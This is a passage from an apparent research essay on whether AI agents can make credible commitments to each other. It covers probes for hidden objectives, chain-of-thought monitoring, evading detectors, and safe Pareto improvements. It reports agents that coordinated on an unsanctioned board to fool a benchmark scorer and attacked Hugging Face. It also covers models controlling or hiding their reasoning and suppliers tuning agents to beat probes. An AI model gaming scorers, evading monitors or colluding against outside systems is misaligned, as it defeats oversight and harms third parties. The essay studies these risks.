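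Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to this model and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words as it began to answer, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden objective. The researchers knew which words to count, so the test was not blind. An auditor who didn't know this would have seen them among more ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

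Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to a blind audit by giving the task to automated agents. Agents that could use the natural language autoencoders found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could do so without the training data, which earlier successes had depended on. The manufacturer would also have to work without the training data, since the supplier is unlikely to share it.

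Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that training a model further on a narrow subject leaves traces that simple tools can detect. This would help the manufacturer if the supplier had trained its agent specifically to cheat, but not if the objective had emerged during general training or the supplier had written it into the prompt.

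### The chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Reading it requires no access to activations. A monitor, usually another language model, uses the text to answer a question about the agent's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced the agent's answer.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable broadly deployed model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which leave out evidence the monitor needs. The gap narrows when both models write at length. It persisted in one set of health questions because Astra's reasoning justified the answer as if Astra had reached it independently, when something in the prompt had influenced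 it.

Astra can also control what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI told the models, for example, to avoid certain words or to alternate upper- and lower-case letters while reasoning. When the chain of thought was roughly 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When it was told to think about anything else during one trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

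OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task requires reasoning. That limits the danger, although breaking a promise may require no more reasoning than answering a trivia question. The comparison also covers only one developer's models, and Astra improved on some measures. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's tests found Astra less likely to overstep its authority. The comparison therefore shows that legibility can fall as capability rises, but it includes too few models to show that this must happen.

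Whether people can still follow models' reasoning in the future may depend partly on design choices. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore compute more without writing out intermediate steps. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

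Even if the agent's chain of thought were perfectly legible, the supplier, which runs the agent, could edit the text before giving it to the manufacturer.

### From average accuracy to one negotiation

Suppose 1% of suppliers' agents hide a goal, and the manufacturer has a probe that flags 94% of those agents and 2% of honest ones. Among 10,000 agents, it flags 94 of the 100 that hide a goal and 198 of the 9,900 that don't. If the manufacturer broke off talks with every flagged agent, about two-thirds of those agents would be honest.

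The probe can still deter cheating despite this many false alarms. Whether a supplier gains by cheating depends on the two error rates, regardless of how many others cheat. If the probe deterred everyone, every flag would be a false alarm, and the harm would be the 2% of cases in which the other agent defects against an honest one.

The error rates have to hold for this agent in this negotiation, but researchers measured them in other settings. Kumar (2026) reports in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes with AUCs above 96% on clean tests are fragile when the style of the text changes. Training on more varied styles brought the AUC back to about 98%, even on styles that the probes had not seen. This suggests that probes can be made to tolerate changes in wording, but it is weaker evidence that they would work when the stakes change or when a deal's terms resemble nothing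 in the training set. A formal proof about the agent would cover every case it was stated for, but nobody can produce one for a model of this size.

### Owners who want to mislead

If a probe's AUC ranges from 63% to 99.7% across eight hidden goals, a supplier that wants to cheat will prefer a goal with an AUC near the bottom of that range. Deterrence therefore depends on the detection rate for the most profitable way of cheating, rather than the average rate.

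The variant on which the probe's AUC was 63% had been trained to underperform on mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may have worked correctly, because the model doesn't necessarily represent itself as having this goal. Once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUC rose to 93%. The probe may therefore work as a lie detector, but the manufacturer cares about what the agent does, including things the agent has no belief about. For example, an agent might sincerely promise delivery on Friday while the supplier's scaffold changes the date without the agent's knowledge.

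The trainers of these test models taught them to conceal their goals in conversation but did not try to disguise the models' activations, as a determined supplier might. A supplier with a copy of the probe could keep adjusting its agent until the probe no longer flagged it. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that whoever builds a network can hide behaviour in it that no feasible inspection would find. Ordinary companies may not go to such lengths, but a clean inspection is weaker evidence when the supplier had the means and a motive to arrange it.

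### Access in both directions

Probes and other activation-based methods require access to the internals of the running model, and in mutual conditional cooperation each side needs that access to the other's model. But developers increasingly guard their weights. OpenAI, for example, encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened access to them.

One-sided access can still be useful when only one side has to trust the other, as with Alice and Bobble's financial assistant. In a negotiation, it would be dangerous. The secret-word tests went best when the oracle had a list of candidate answers, and the possible values of a price limit are easy to list. If the manufacturer opened its agent to inspection as a sign of good faith, it might reveal its price limit, which it most wants to keep secret.

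Mutual access also creates a timing problem. If each agent decides only after examining the other's activations, neither has made a decision when the other looks. The agents would have to inspect something more stable, such as a general disposition to reciprocate. But the cloud-provider variant shows how much a model's apparent disposition can depend on its prompt.

### Whether a weak signal is enough

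With the payoffs used here, a conditional cooperator needs a detector that catches about a third of defectors and raises few false alarms. It doesn't have to understand its opponent. Several weak tools could meet this standard together. For example, two independent tools that each catch 20% of defectors without false alarms would together catch 36%. The best probe results exceed the standard, and even the oracles' modest accuracy looks promising.

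However, these figures come from subjects whose owners weren't trying to beat the tool. A supplier that can disguise its agent completely gains almost 1 in each game from defecting. If creating the disguise reduced its payoff once by 500, it would recover that loss after a little over 500 games, a number that an agent negotiating all day could soon reach. Weak detection would work best for rare, high-stakes deals in which neither party can foresee how the other will inspect it.

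A trusted third party could make evasion harder. It could run the tools on both agents, keep its methods secret, and change them often enough that a method of evading them wouldn't work for long. If it announced only whether each agent passed, neither company would have to show the other its weights or price limit. It could also examine the agents during the talks, when a goal that depends on the prompt would be active. Both companies would have to trust it with their models, though secure hardware might reduce the trust required. The third party would also need to see the scaffold, since the software around an honest model could still change the order.

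## Which unit is the player when one model runs as many instances

Even a perfect inspection of the supplier's agent covers only the system that the manufacturer inspected. If the supplier runs a hundred instances, the manufacturer also needs to know whether a promise from one binds the others, and who could change them all after the inspection. Program games avoid this problem because each player submits one program and nobody can alter it afterwards. For a deployed agent, at least six different things could count as "the program".

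| Unit | What its commitment would bind | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | A tendency of every instance, including those that other companies run | The developer, by retraining, and to some extent anyone who writes a prompt |
| **Weights with a prompt** | How the model tends to behave in one role | Whoever edits the prompt |
| **Scaffolded system** | Actions, as far as the code controls them | Whoever can change the code |
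| **One instance** | What that run does until it ends | The instance itself, or whoever stops it |
| **Group of instances** | The members, if they follow common rules | Any member that breaks the rules, or whoever stops the group |
| **Company** | Everything that the company operates | The company, unless a court or another outsider can hold it to its word |

The weights alone cannot guarantee how an instance will behave, because a model with the same weights can behave very differently when its prompt and software change. This is a problem for treating the weights as the player, which seems a natural choice because all the instances share them. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI describes a test of how often a model breaks into computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the software and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products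 could cut this rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts it uses for testing research models.

A promise by any of these units is worth little if somebody who has promised nothing can override the unit. For example, an instance may sincerely agree to a price while the supplier remains free to rewrite the instance's prompt. It therefore makes sense to treat the supplier as the player in the negotiation, since it receives the payoffs, and to count as its program only what it can't change before the deal is complete.

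### A hundred promises

Suppose each of the supplier's 100 instances has made a promise to a different customer and keeps it with probability 0.99. If the instances behave independently, the probability that all of them keep their promises is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

To raise this to 0.99, each instance would have to keep its promise with probability 0.9999.

Instances with the same weights and similar prompts are unlikely to lapse independently. In the extreme case, lapses depend entirely on something the instances share, such as an ambiguous sentence in that day's prompt. Then all 100 keep their promises with probability 0.99 and all 100 break them with probability 0.01. In a less extreme case, no instance lapses on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth each has an independent 10% chance of lapsing. Each instance is still 99% reliable on average, but the probability that all 100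 keep their promises on a given day is 0.90.

Correlation can also make it less likely that all the promises hold. If the 100 instances each promise a customer a lorry for Friday and the supplier owns only 99, exactly one promise fails. When each customer is equally likely to go without, each promise still holds with probability 0.99, but the probability that all of them hold is zero. A reliability of 0.99 per instance is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.99 that all 100 promises hold.

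In all of these cases, one promise in a hundred fails on average. Which pattern is worst depends on the harm the failures would cause. If all the instances know the same secret and a single leak would expose it, failures with a shared cause are much better than independent ones, because the risk of a leak is 1% instead of 63%. But a customer who buys through all 100 instances might cope with one missing delivery and go bankrupt if all of them failed at once. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among the risks of relying on many similar agents. Correlated failures also make testing harder, since testing a hundred instances under today's prompt reveals little about lapses that tomorrow's prompt might cause.

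### One player split into copies

Suppose the manufacturer needs one part, and two of its instances must each decide whether to order it. The manufacturer gains 1 if exactly one instance orders and 0 otherwise. This is a team game, in which several decision-makers share a payoff but can't necessarily share information.

If both instances have the same prompt and always give their most probable answer, they do the same thing and the manufacturer gets nothing. If each orders independently with probability $r$, the average payoff is $2r(1-r)$, which is at most 1/2. Giving the instances different labels and a rule that only the first one orders raises the payoff to 1.

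Copies make a mistake if they treat each other's choices as fixed. Suppose both order with probability 0.4, for an average payoff of 0.48, and one of them reconsiders. If the other's probability stayed at 0.4, ordering would yield 0.6 and not ordering would yield 0.4, so it decides to order for certain. But the other copy applies the same procedure to the same input and reaches the same decision, so both order and the payoff falls to zero. Because one procedure produces both choices, it can only set a single value of $r$ for both copies.

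The arithmetic is the same for a single instance that faces the decision twice and has no memory of the first time. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, and it makes the timing of random draws matter. If the instance draws once in advance and follows the result both times, it does the same thing twice and gets nothing, but if it draws separately each time, it can earn 1/2. A player who remembers everything could do equally well either way. Running copies of a language model with the same prompt and the same random seed is equivalent to drawing once. A note from one copy to the other, or from the instance to its later self, solves the problem.

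When one principal controls both sides of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same reasoning leads to cooperation. Two instances that each cooperate with probability $p$ get $2p$ apiece, so the principal should set $p = 1$. The reasoning doesn't apply to a manufacturer and a supplier that use the same model, because each can rewrite its own prompt without changing the other's.

### Whether models cooperate with their copies

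In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether language models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the players. With two players, each point in the pool returns only 0.8 to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player who treats the other's contributions as fixed should contribute nothing. But if all players are copies that always contribute the same amount $c$, each gets $10 + 0.6c$ per round, so even selfish copies do best by contributing everything.

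In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the same model. When both prompts asked for collective welfare, describing the opponent as the same model lowered the four models' contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points. When both asked for selfish play, it raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

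These effects depended heavily on the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes remarked on the constant reminders of who its opponent was, and in one game it complained about getting a seventh reminder. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning, the differences shrank to at most about 1.3 points and went in both directions.

The third study used four real copies of a model at a time. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to prioritise mutual benefit, it contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more if the prompt said that the others were copies, the opposite of its behaviour in the first study. With selfish prompts, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant change, and Llama 4 started to defect earlier. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any prompt.

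The players in the third study were copies whether or not the prompt told them, so the comparison measures the effect of being told. If the models had reasoned that copies will contribute equally, the selfish ones should have contributed nearly everything once they were told. They didn't do this consistently, though all four models are now old. Most of the newer models that Kundu and colleagues tested always cooperated at a similarity score of 100%, but they too were responding to a statement in the prompt that they couldn't verify.

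### Agents that gave up their own runs

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

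Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. The agents looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Some experiments on the scorer required an agent to risk failing its own task. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information to the others. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another urged it to "honor commit", arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent reluctantly agreed, but METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

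A modest concern for others would explain many of these sacrifices, even though they look like the choices of a team with one payoff. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task and could raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. By giving up its run, it loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 0.3. It would do this if it valued another agent's success at more than a fifteenth of its own. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they expected to lose even less.

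Agents also had reasons of their own to join the attack. METR had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The labelers found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and a wish to help other agents or the collective in 21. METR did not check these labels closely.

Habit is another possible explanation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a dedicated tool, and believes that this training generalised to improvised channels. If so, an agent might help its peers because helping was rewarded in training, without working out what was best for the group.

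The agents were certainly organised as a group to some extent. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents adopted rules for holding and vetoing actions, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack. Modelling each run as a separate player interested only in its own score would have predicted this behaviour badly.

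But the group did not have one decision procedure. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Others overwrote each other's work. The agent that had first suggested one type of experiment in which agents put themselves at risk cancelled its own because the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. Another refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them, which a single player would not need to do.

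The group also didn't match the instances of any one model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, while most of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part. OpenAI calls the participants an "automated agent collective". The term describes their joint activity well enough, but that activity doesn't show that the collective had stable preferences or could have kept a promise to an outsider. For example, Hugging Face could not have negotiated a ceasefire with it, because no agent had the power to make the others comply.

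The evidence may also make the group look more united than it was. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and METR warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

### When the program changes after the promise

Early on 12 July, most of the attack's coordinators and a large share of the other agents stopped running. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended the runs. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, so no instance would have been running to keep any promise that one had made about the following week.

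Instances can partly overcome this by handing over their work. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent continued the research. Agents also backed up notes on the board because their containers, the isolated environments they worked in, sometimes reset. METR says a reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so the agent could read them to learn what it had forgotten. A successor can read a promise in the same way, but nothing makes it accept the promise as its own.

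A model update creates a similar break without stopping the service. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of 100 trials of a Prisoner's Dilemma, while o1, a reasoning model from the same developer, cooperated in 16%. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier both start with agents that cooperate 95% of the time. With the payoffs used here, each averages 1.9. If the supplier then switches to a model that cooperates 16% of the time, its average rises to 2.69 and the manufacturer's falls to −0.47. The supplier may have wanted only a more capable model, but the effect on the manufacturer is the same as if the supplier had deliberately defected.

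Both models are old, and another prompt might have narrowed the gap. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences in cooperation between providers and between generations of models.

In a program game, an update amounts to submitting a new program after the opponent has read the old one. The supplier could promise to keep the same version until the deal is complete, or to give notice of any change so that the manufacturer can inspect the new version before relying on it. Keeping the same version requires proof of which version is running, which attestation can provide, and requires the old version to remain available. If the supplier rents a closed model, the developer can retire it regardless of what the supplier has promised its customers.

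### Firms and states are not single agents either

One reply is that companies and governments have never been unitary players. A company may have thousands of employees who disagree, forget and resign, yet it signs contracts that last for decades. A treaty can remain in force after every minister who negotiated it has left office. This is possible because rules determine who may commit the organisation and make the commitment binding on their successors. For example, a company is bound by a purchase contract that its director signs, but normally not by a warehouse worker's remark.

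This is a good reply to the claim that a player must have a single mind. Duclaux and colleagues already allow for it by counting bylaws and constitutions as programs. An operator of language-model agents could do the same. The supplier's hundred instances could all negotiate, but the scaffold would treat an offer as binding only after one authorised process had signed it. The scaffold would then record the promise where every later instance and model version had to consult it. Ordinary code could carry out simple promises, such as charging the agreed price, so they would no longer depend on a hundred separate choices by the model. The agents on the message board took a step in this direction by using signatures, but they had no rule for whose signature counted, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

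A company's contracts are credible partly because of its internal procedures and partly because a customer can sue if its employees fail to deliver, in which case the company may have to pay from its assets. An instance has no assets, and the supplier may lose nothing by stopping it. The supplier can therefore commit either by restricting what its agents are able to do, which is close to submitting a program, or by accepting liability for what they do, which requires a court or some other outsider to enforce payment. Liability has the advantage of surviving an update or the retirement of the model, since the company owes the debt whichever version made the promise.

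## How safe Pareto improvements work and what they assume

Even if courts would enforce any promise the manufacturer and the supplier made to each other, the companies might not reach a deal. Each wants at least as much as it expects to get without one, and their expectations may be incompatible. The game of Chicken illustrates this problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to dare or to swerve.

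| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If exactly one player dares, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so the game has two equilibria without randomness, and each player prefers the one in which it dares. Choosing between these equilibria by coin toss would give each player 3 on average. But a player who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5 without a deal. If both are sure, no deal can give both what they expect, since their payoffs never add up to more than 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that each player also has a reason to claim that it expects 5, whatever it really expects, because the claim gives the other player a reason to swerve.

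The folk theorems don't settle this dispute, because they don't determine which of the many sustainable agreements the players would accept. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves the dispute unresolved but replaces each possible outcome with a better version of that outcome, so the players never have to agree on which one would have happened.

### Two assumptions about play

We can compare a changed game with the original only if we know something about how play in the two is related. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about this relationship.

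An action is strictly dominated if another action gives the same player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. The dominance assumption is that players never choose such an action and that removing it doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. Removing one action may make another strictly dominated, so the removal continues until none are left.

The correspondence assumption is that players play isomorphic games in corresponding ways. Two games are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by relabelling the actions and replacing each payoff $v_i$ of player $i$ with $m_i v_i + b_i$, where $m_i$ is positive. Changing the payoffs this way doesn't affect which of two gambles a player prefers if the player cares only about its average payoff.

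Under these assumptions, a changed game is an SPI if, once dominated actions are removed, it is isomorphic to the original and each of its outcomes is at least as good for every player as the corresponding original outcome. At least one outcome must also be strictly better for at least one player. Checking these conditions doesn't require knowing how likely any outcome is.

Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the dominance assumption becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, yet two copies of DupocBot cooperate. The correspondence assumption can fail when labels or customs suggest which equilibrium to expect, as when everyone knows that the older driver never swerves. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that we should treat such context as information beyond the actions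 and payoffs that define a game. Where context matters, the assumption then either doesn't apply or requires translating the context along with the actions.

They also show that the two assumptions are consistent, using hypothetical players who own a book with one page for each family of isomorphic games. To play any game, the players remove the dominated actions, find the page for the resulting game's family and follow its recommendation. These players satisfy both assumptions, so such agents are possible, but this leaves open whether any existing agent is like that.

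### A token game for Chicken

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the second player a third action, Concede, which yields 8 for the first player and 0 for the second, whatever the first player does. Swerving always gives the second player at least 1, so it strictly dominates conceding. Under the dominance assumption, the game therefore reduces to the Chicken above. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and players who can promise payments can share that total.

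They do this through a token game. Each player writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at once. The words matter only because the players have promised in advance what they will do after each pair of announcements.

| Announcements (first, second) | What the players then do | First pays second | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare, Swerve** | First dares, second concedes | 3 | 5, 3 |
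| **Swerve, Dare** | First dares, second concedes | 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Swerve, Swerve** | First dares, second concedes | 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Dare, Dare** | A shared random draw: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | 0 | −2, −2 |

The last row gives each player $\tfrac{5}{12}(-9) + \tfrac{7}{12}(3) = -2$ on average. Every payoff $v$ from Chicken has become $0.5v + 2.5$. A clash worth −9 becomes −2, (5, 1) becomes (5, 3) and (3, 3) becomes (4, 4). The new payoff is higher when $v$ is below 5 and the same when $v$ is 5, so even a player certain of winning loses nothing by agreeing.

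The deal has to keep the clash bad enough to preserve the original incentives, which is why the players promise to risk a real clash when they could promise never to have one. Suppose that two announcements of "Dare" led to 4 each. Announcing "Dare" would then be better than announcing "Swerve" whatever the other player did, so both would announce it. A player who would have won 5 in the original game would get only 4.

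Multiplying the payoffs by 0.5 preserves the players' preferences between strategies. Compared with swerving, daring now gains 1 instead of 2 if the other player swerves, and loses 5 instead of 10 if the other player dares. Because both numbers have halved, a player in either game is indifferent between the two choices when the other dares with probability 1/6. If both players dare with that probability, they clash one time in 36 in either game.

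Other formulas work too. With $v + 1$, a win is worth 6 and a clash −8. A player who expects to win would prefer $v + 1$, while one who fears a clash would prefer $0.5v + 2.5$. The players may therefore disagree about which improvement to adopt, even though each is better than none. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

### When the milder game leads to more clashes

The guarantee fails if the players treat the two games differently. Suppose the original game would end in (5, 1) or (1, 5) with equal chance, which is worth 3 to each player. Suppose the token game leads to a clash with probability $x$, and otherwise to (5, 3) or (3, 5) equally often. Each player then averages

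$$4(1-x) - 2x = 4 - 6x,$$

which is less than 3 once $x$ exceeds 1/6. Every outcome of the token game is at least as good as its counterpart, but the players are worse off because they reach the worst one more often.

Players who care only about their average payoff have no reason to become bolder. But some agents might risk a loss of 2 when they would not risk a loss of 9, and agents that make more mistakes when less is at stake might also become bolder. In a standard model of such mistakes, the odds of daring rather than swerving are $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the average gain from daring. Two players of this kind clash 6.5% of the time in Chicken and 9.3% of the time in the token game. Breaking the assumption therefore removes the players' guarantee in this case, but their average payoff still rises, from about 2.2 to 3.4.

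For language-model agents, the scaffold could serve part of the purpose of Oesterheld and Conitzer's book by converting every game to a standard scale before the model sees it. The model would then receive the same numbers for Chicken and for the token game. Experiments would have to test whether models respond to differences in how a game is presented.

### Changing what a delegate wants

SPIs grew out of surrogate goals, which are goals added to an agent to draw threats towards something its principal doesn't care about. For example, a company might have its agent value a worthless decoy file as highly as the real customer records. An extortionist could then threaten to delete the decoy instead of the records, and if the negotiation failed, the company would lose only the decoy. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed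 the idea in unpublished work at the organisation in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to send its army or only its leader. Sending the army strictly dominates, because an army can invade a country that has none ready, so both countries send armies by default. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both sent only their leaders, the payoffs would be the same, except that each country would get 1 if both demanded the desert.

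The countries' parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions. The parliaments can agree to tell the commissions to leave the armies at home, and to treat the outcome where both countries make demands as if it were still worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so by the correspondence assumption they make the same demands. If both countries make demands, the result is now harmless instead of a war.

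This is a bigger improvement than the Chicken token game offers, because a clash no longer harms either country. But each parliament now has a reason to cheat by privately telling its commission to demand the desert whatever happens. Demanding gives the parliament 2 if the other country refrains and 1 if it doesn't, compared with 1 and 0 if it refrains. The other parliament therefore needs to know that the commission is bargaining as if both countries demanding the desert were worth −3. The parliaments could help ensure this by publicly contracting to pay the commissions according to the altered numbers. An AI agent would need to have the altered preference, and the other side would need a way to confirm it.

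Program equilibrium can supply the conditional part of the agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer let programs include an instruction to play a given game as well as possible, without specifying how. Each country's program checks whether the other's is analogous. If it is, the program has its representative play the altered game. If not, the program sends the army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a program equilibrium exists for every SPI, provided that default play gives each player at least its floor. A principal can submit such a program without understanding how its representative makes decisions, but it still has to trust that the instruction to play the altered game means the same thing on both sides.

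Sometimes only one side has to alter its delegate. In another of their examples, two robots each choose between two projects. They do better if they choose the same project, but their owners disagree about which is better. The first robot can also steal from a shared resource, and the second can restrict access to it. By default the first robot steals and the second restricts access, so matching gives the owners 2 and 4, or 4 and 2, depending on the project. If the first owner rules out stealing and adjusts how its robot values the projects, the second robot gives free access. Matching then gives the owners 3 and 5, or 5 and 3. The second owner changes nothing, and only the first owner's robot has to be transparent.

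### Promises that others can check afterwards

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* says that altered preferences can't be verified when people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own minds. It studies promises that others can check by watching what the players do, so that a breach can be punished by a court or by the loss of a good reputation. The players don't need delegates and keep their own preferences.

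The simplest such promise is disarmament, which means giving up certain actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can give up defecting. But in the dispute over the desert, giving up armies is not enough. Without armies, demanding the desert strictly dominates refraining, so both countries would demand it and get 1 each. A country that would have won 2 by default would then be worse off. Deciding whether a game has a disarmament SPI is NP-complete, and therefore hard for large games, as is deciding whether it has an SPI that alters a delegate's preferences.

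Token games are easier to analyse. If the players can use shared random draws, a computer can decide efficiently whether an SPI exists. Payments aren't always necessary. In one example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default, each claims only the disputed part, either by announcement or with its navy. If both make announcements, they get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they get −10 each. Claiming the whole seaway is strictly dominated. But if both countries claimed all of it, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1 respectively, and the total of 7 is higher than in any default outcome.

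The token game turns each payoff $v$ into $0.6v + 2$, so (5, 0) becomes (5, 2). To produce (5, 2), the countries promise to hold a lottery with a two-thirds chance of (8, −1) and a one-third chance of (−1, 8). They need a way to show that the draw was fair, such as a public source of randomness. (For two navies, the paper's table gives −5.5 each, which doesn't fit its own formula. The right figure is −4, which the countries can reach with equal chances of (2, 2) and (−10, −10).)

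Token games need an outcome like this, one that the players would never choose by default but that produces more to share. Chicken without Concede has no such outcome. Its outcomes (5, 1) and (1, 5) are efficient, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing, so an SPI must leave both unchanged. For each player, the formula $mv + b$ must then map 5 to 5 and 1 to 1. This requires $m = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the payoff from a clash stays at −9.

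*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers default-conditional commitments, which can help even in plain Chicken. The players reveal how they would have played and promise to replace bad combinations of actions. For instance, if both would have dared, they both swerve and get 3 each. If all the players can make such commitments, an SPI exists whenever at least one outcome that remains after removing dominated actions is inefficient.

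The agreement relies on players revealing their defaults, which is its weak point. Anyone can see afterwards whether the players swerved, but not what they would have done without the agreement. If players could simply state their defaults, both would say "dare", because under this agreement a default of "dare" is worth 5 or 3 and a default of "swerve" only 3 or 1. A software agent might be able to prove its default by handing over a copy that the other side can run.

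### Payments and outside bettors

In newer work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study how much more players can achieve if they can also promise to transfer money. One example raises the first player's payoff for winning Chicken from 5 to 6. The highest total payoff is then 7, but the total is still 6 when the second player wins, which leaves room for improvement. A token game with payments can turn each of the first player's payoffs $v$ into $0.8v + 1.2$ and leave the second player's unchanged. The first player then gets -6 instead of -9 from a clash. Only the first player benefits, but the game has no dominated actions, and in such games most earlier methods offer nothing beyond agreeing on a single set of payoffs.

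Players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff. This can create an SPI where none existed, because one player's payoff can then rise without the other's having to rise too. But if two players have no SPI through an ordinary token game, destroying payoffs can benefit at most one of them.

In the original Chicken without Concede, the payoffs in every peaceful outcome add up to 6, so payments between the players don't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld bring in an outside investor. The players hold a token game with the original payoffs but promise to settle peacefully whatever they announce. If both announce "Dare", each must still end up with −9, or −18 in total. A peaceful outcome produces 6, so the players must give away 24. Before play begins, they sell the investor the right to receive this 24.

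If the investor thinks the chance of two "Dare" announcements is 1/36, the right is worth $24/36 = 2/3$. The players split the price and gain 1/3 each in every outcome, so their incentives don't change. If the investor's estimate is correct, their average total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game can provide.

The players still don't need to estimate any probabilities, though the investor does. Such schemes exist for nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can vary, but they need safeguards. The investor profits from a clash, so it must be unable to influence play. The players mustn't make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by binding themselves to be aggressive. They also shouldn't learn the price until they have played, because it might change what they expect of each other. The promise to pay is credible only if the players have the money.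 After two announcements of "Dare", nothing has been destroyed but each player must still hand over 12, which an AI agent without assets of its own couldn't do.

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. Token games with payments produced SPIs substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. Allowing payments helped token games far more than the other approaches. The experiments did not include outside bettors.

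The results also depended on what counts as a dominated action. Removing actions that are worse than some random mixture of other actions made SPIs between 11.3% and 53.4% more common, in relative terms, depending on the method. Payments tended to make it harder to choose between SPIs, since they let players shift the gains from one player to the other. Disputes over which SPI to choose tended to be easiest to resolve when players altered their delegates' preferences. Real conflicts have more structure than the random numbers used in the experiments. The experiments also took both assumptions for granted, so they measured how often an SPI exists in theory.

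### Programs that renegotiate

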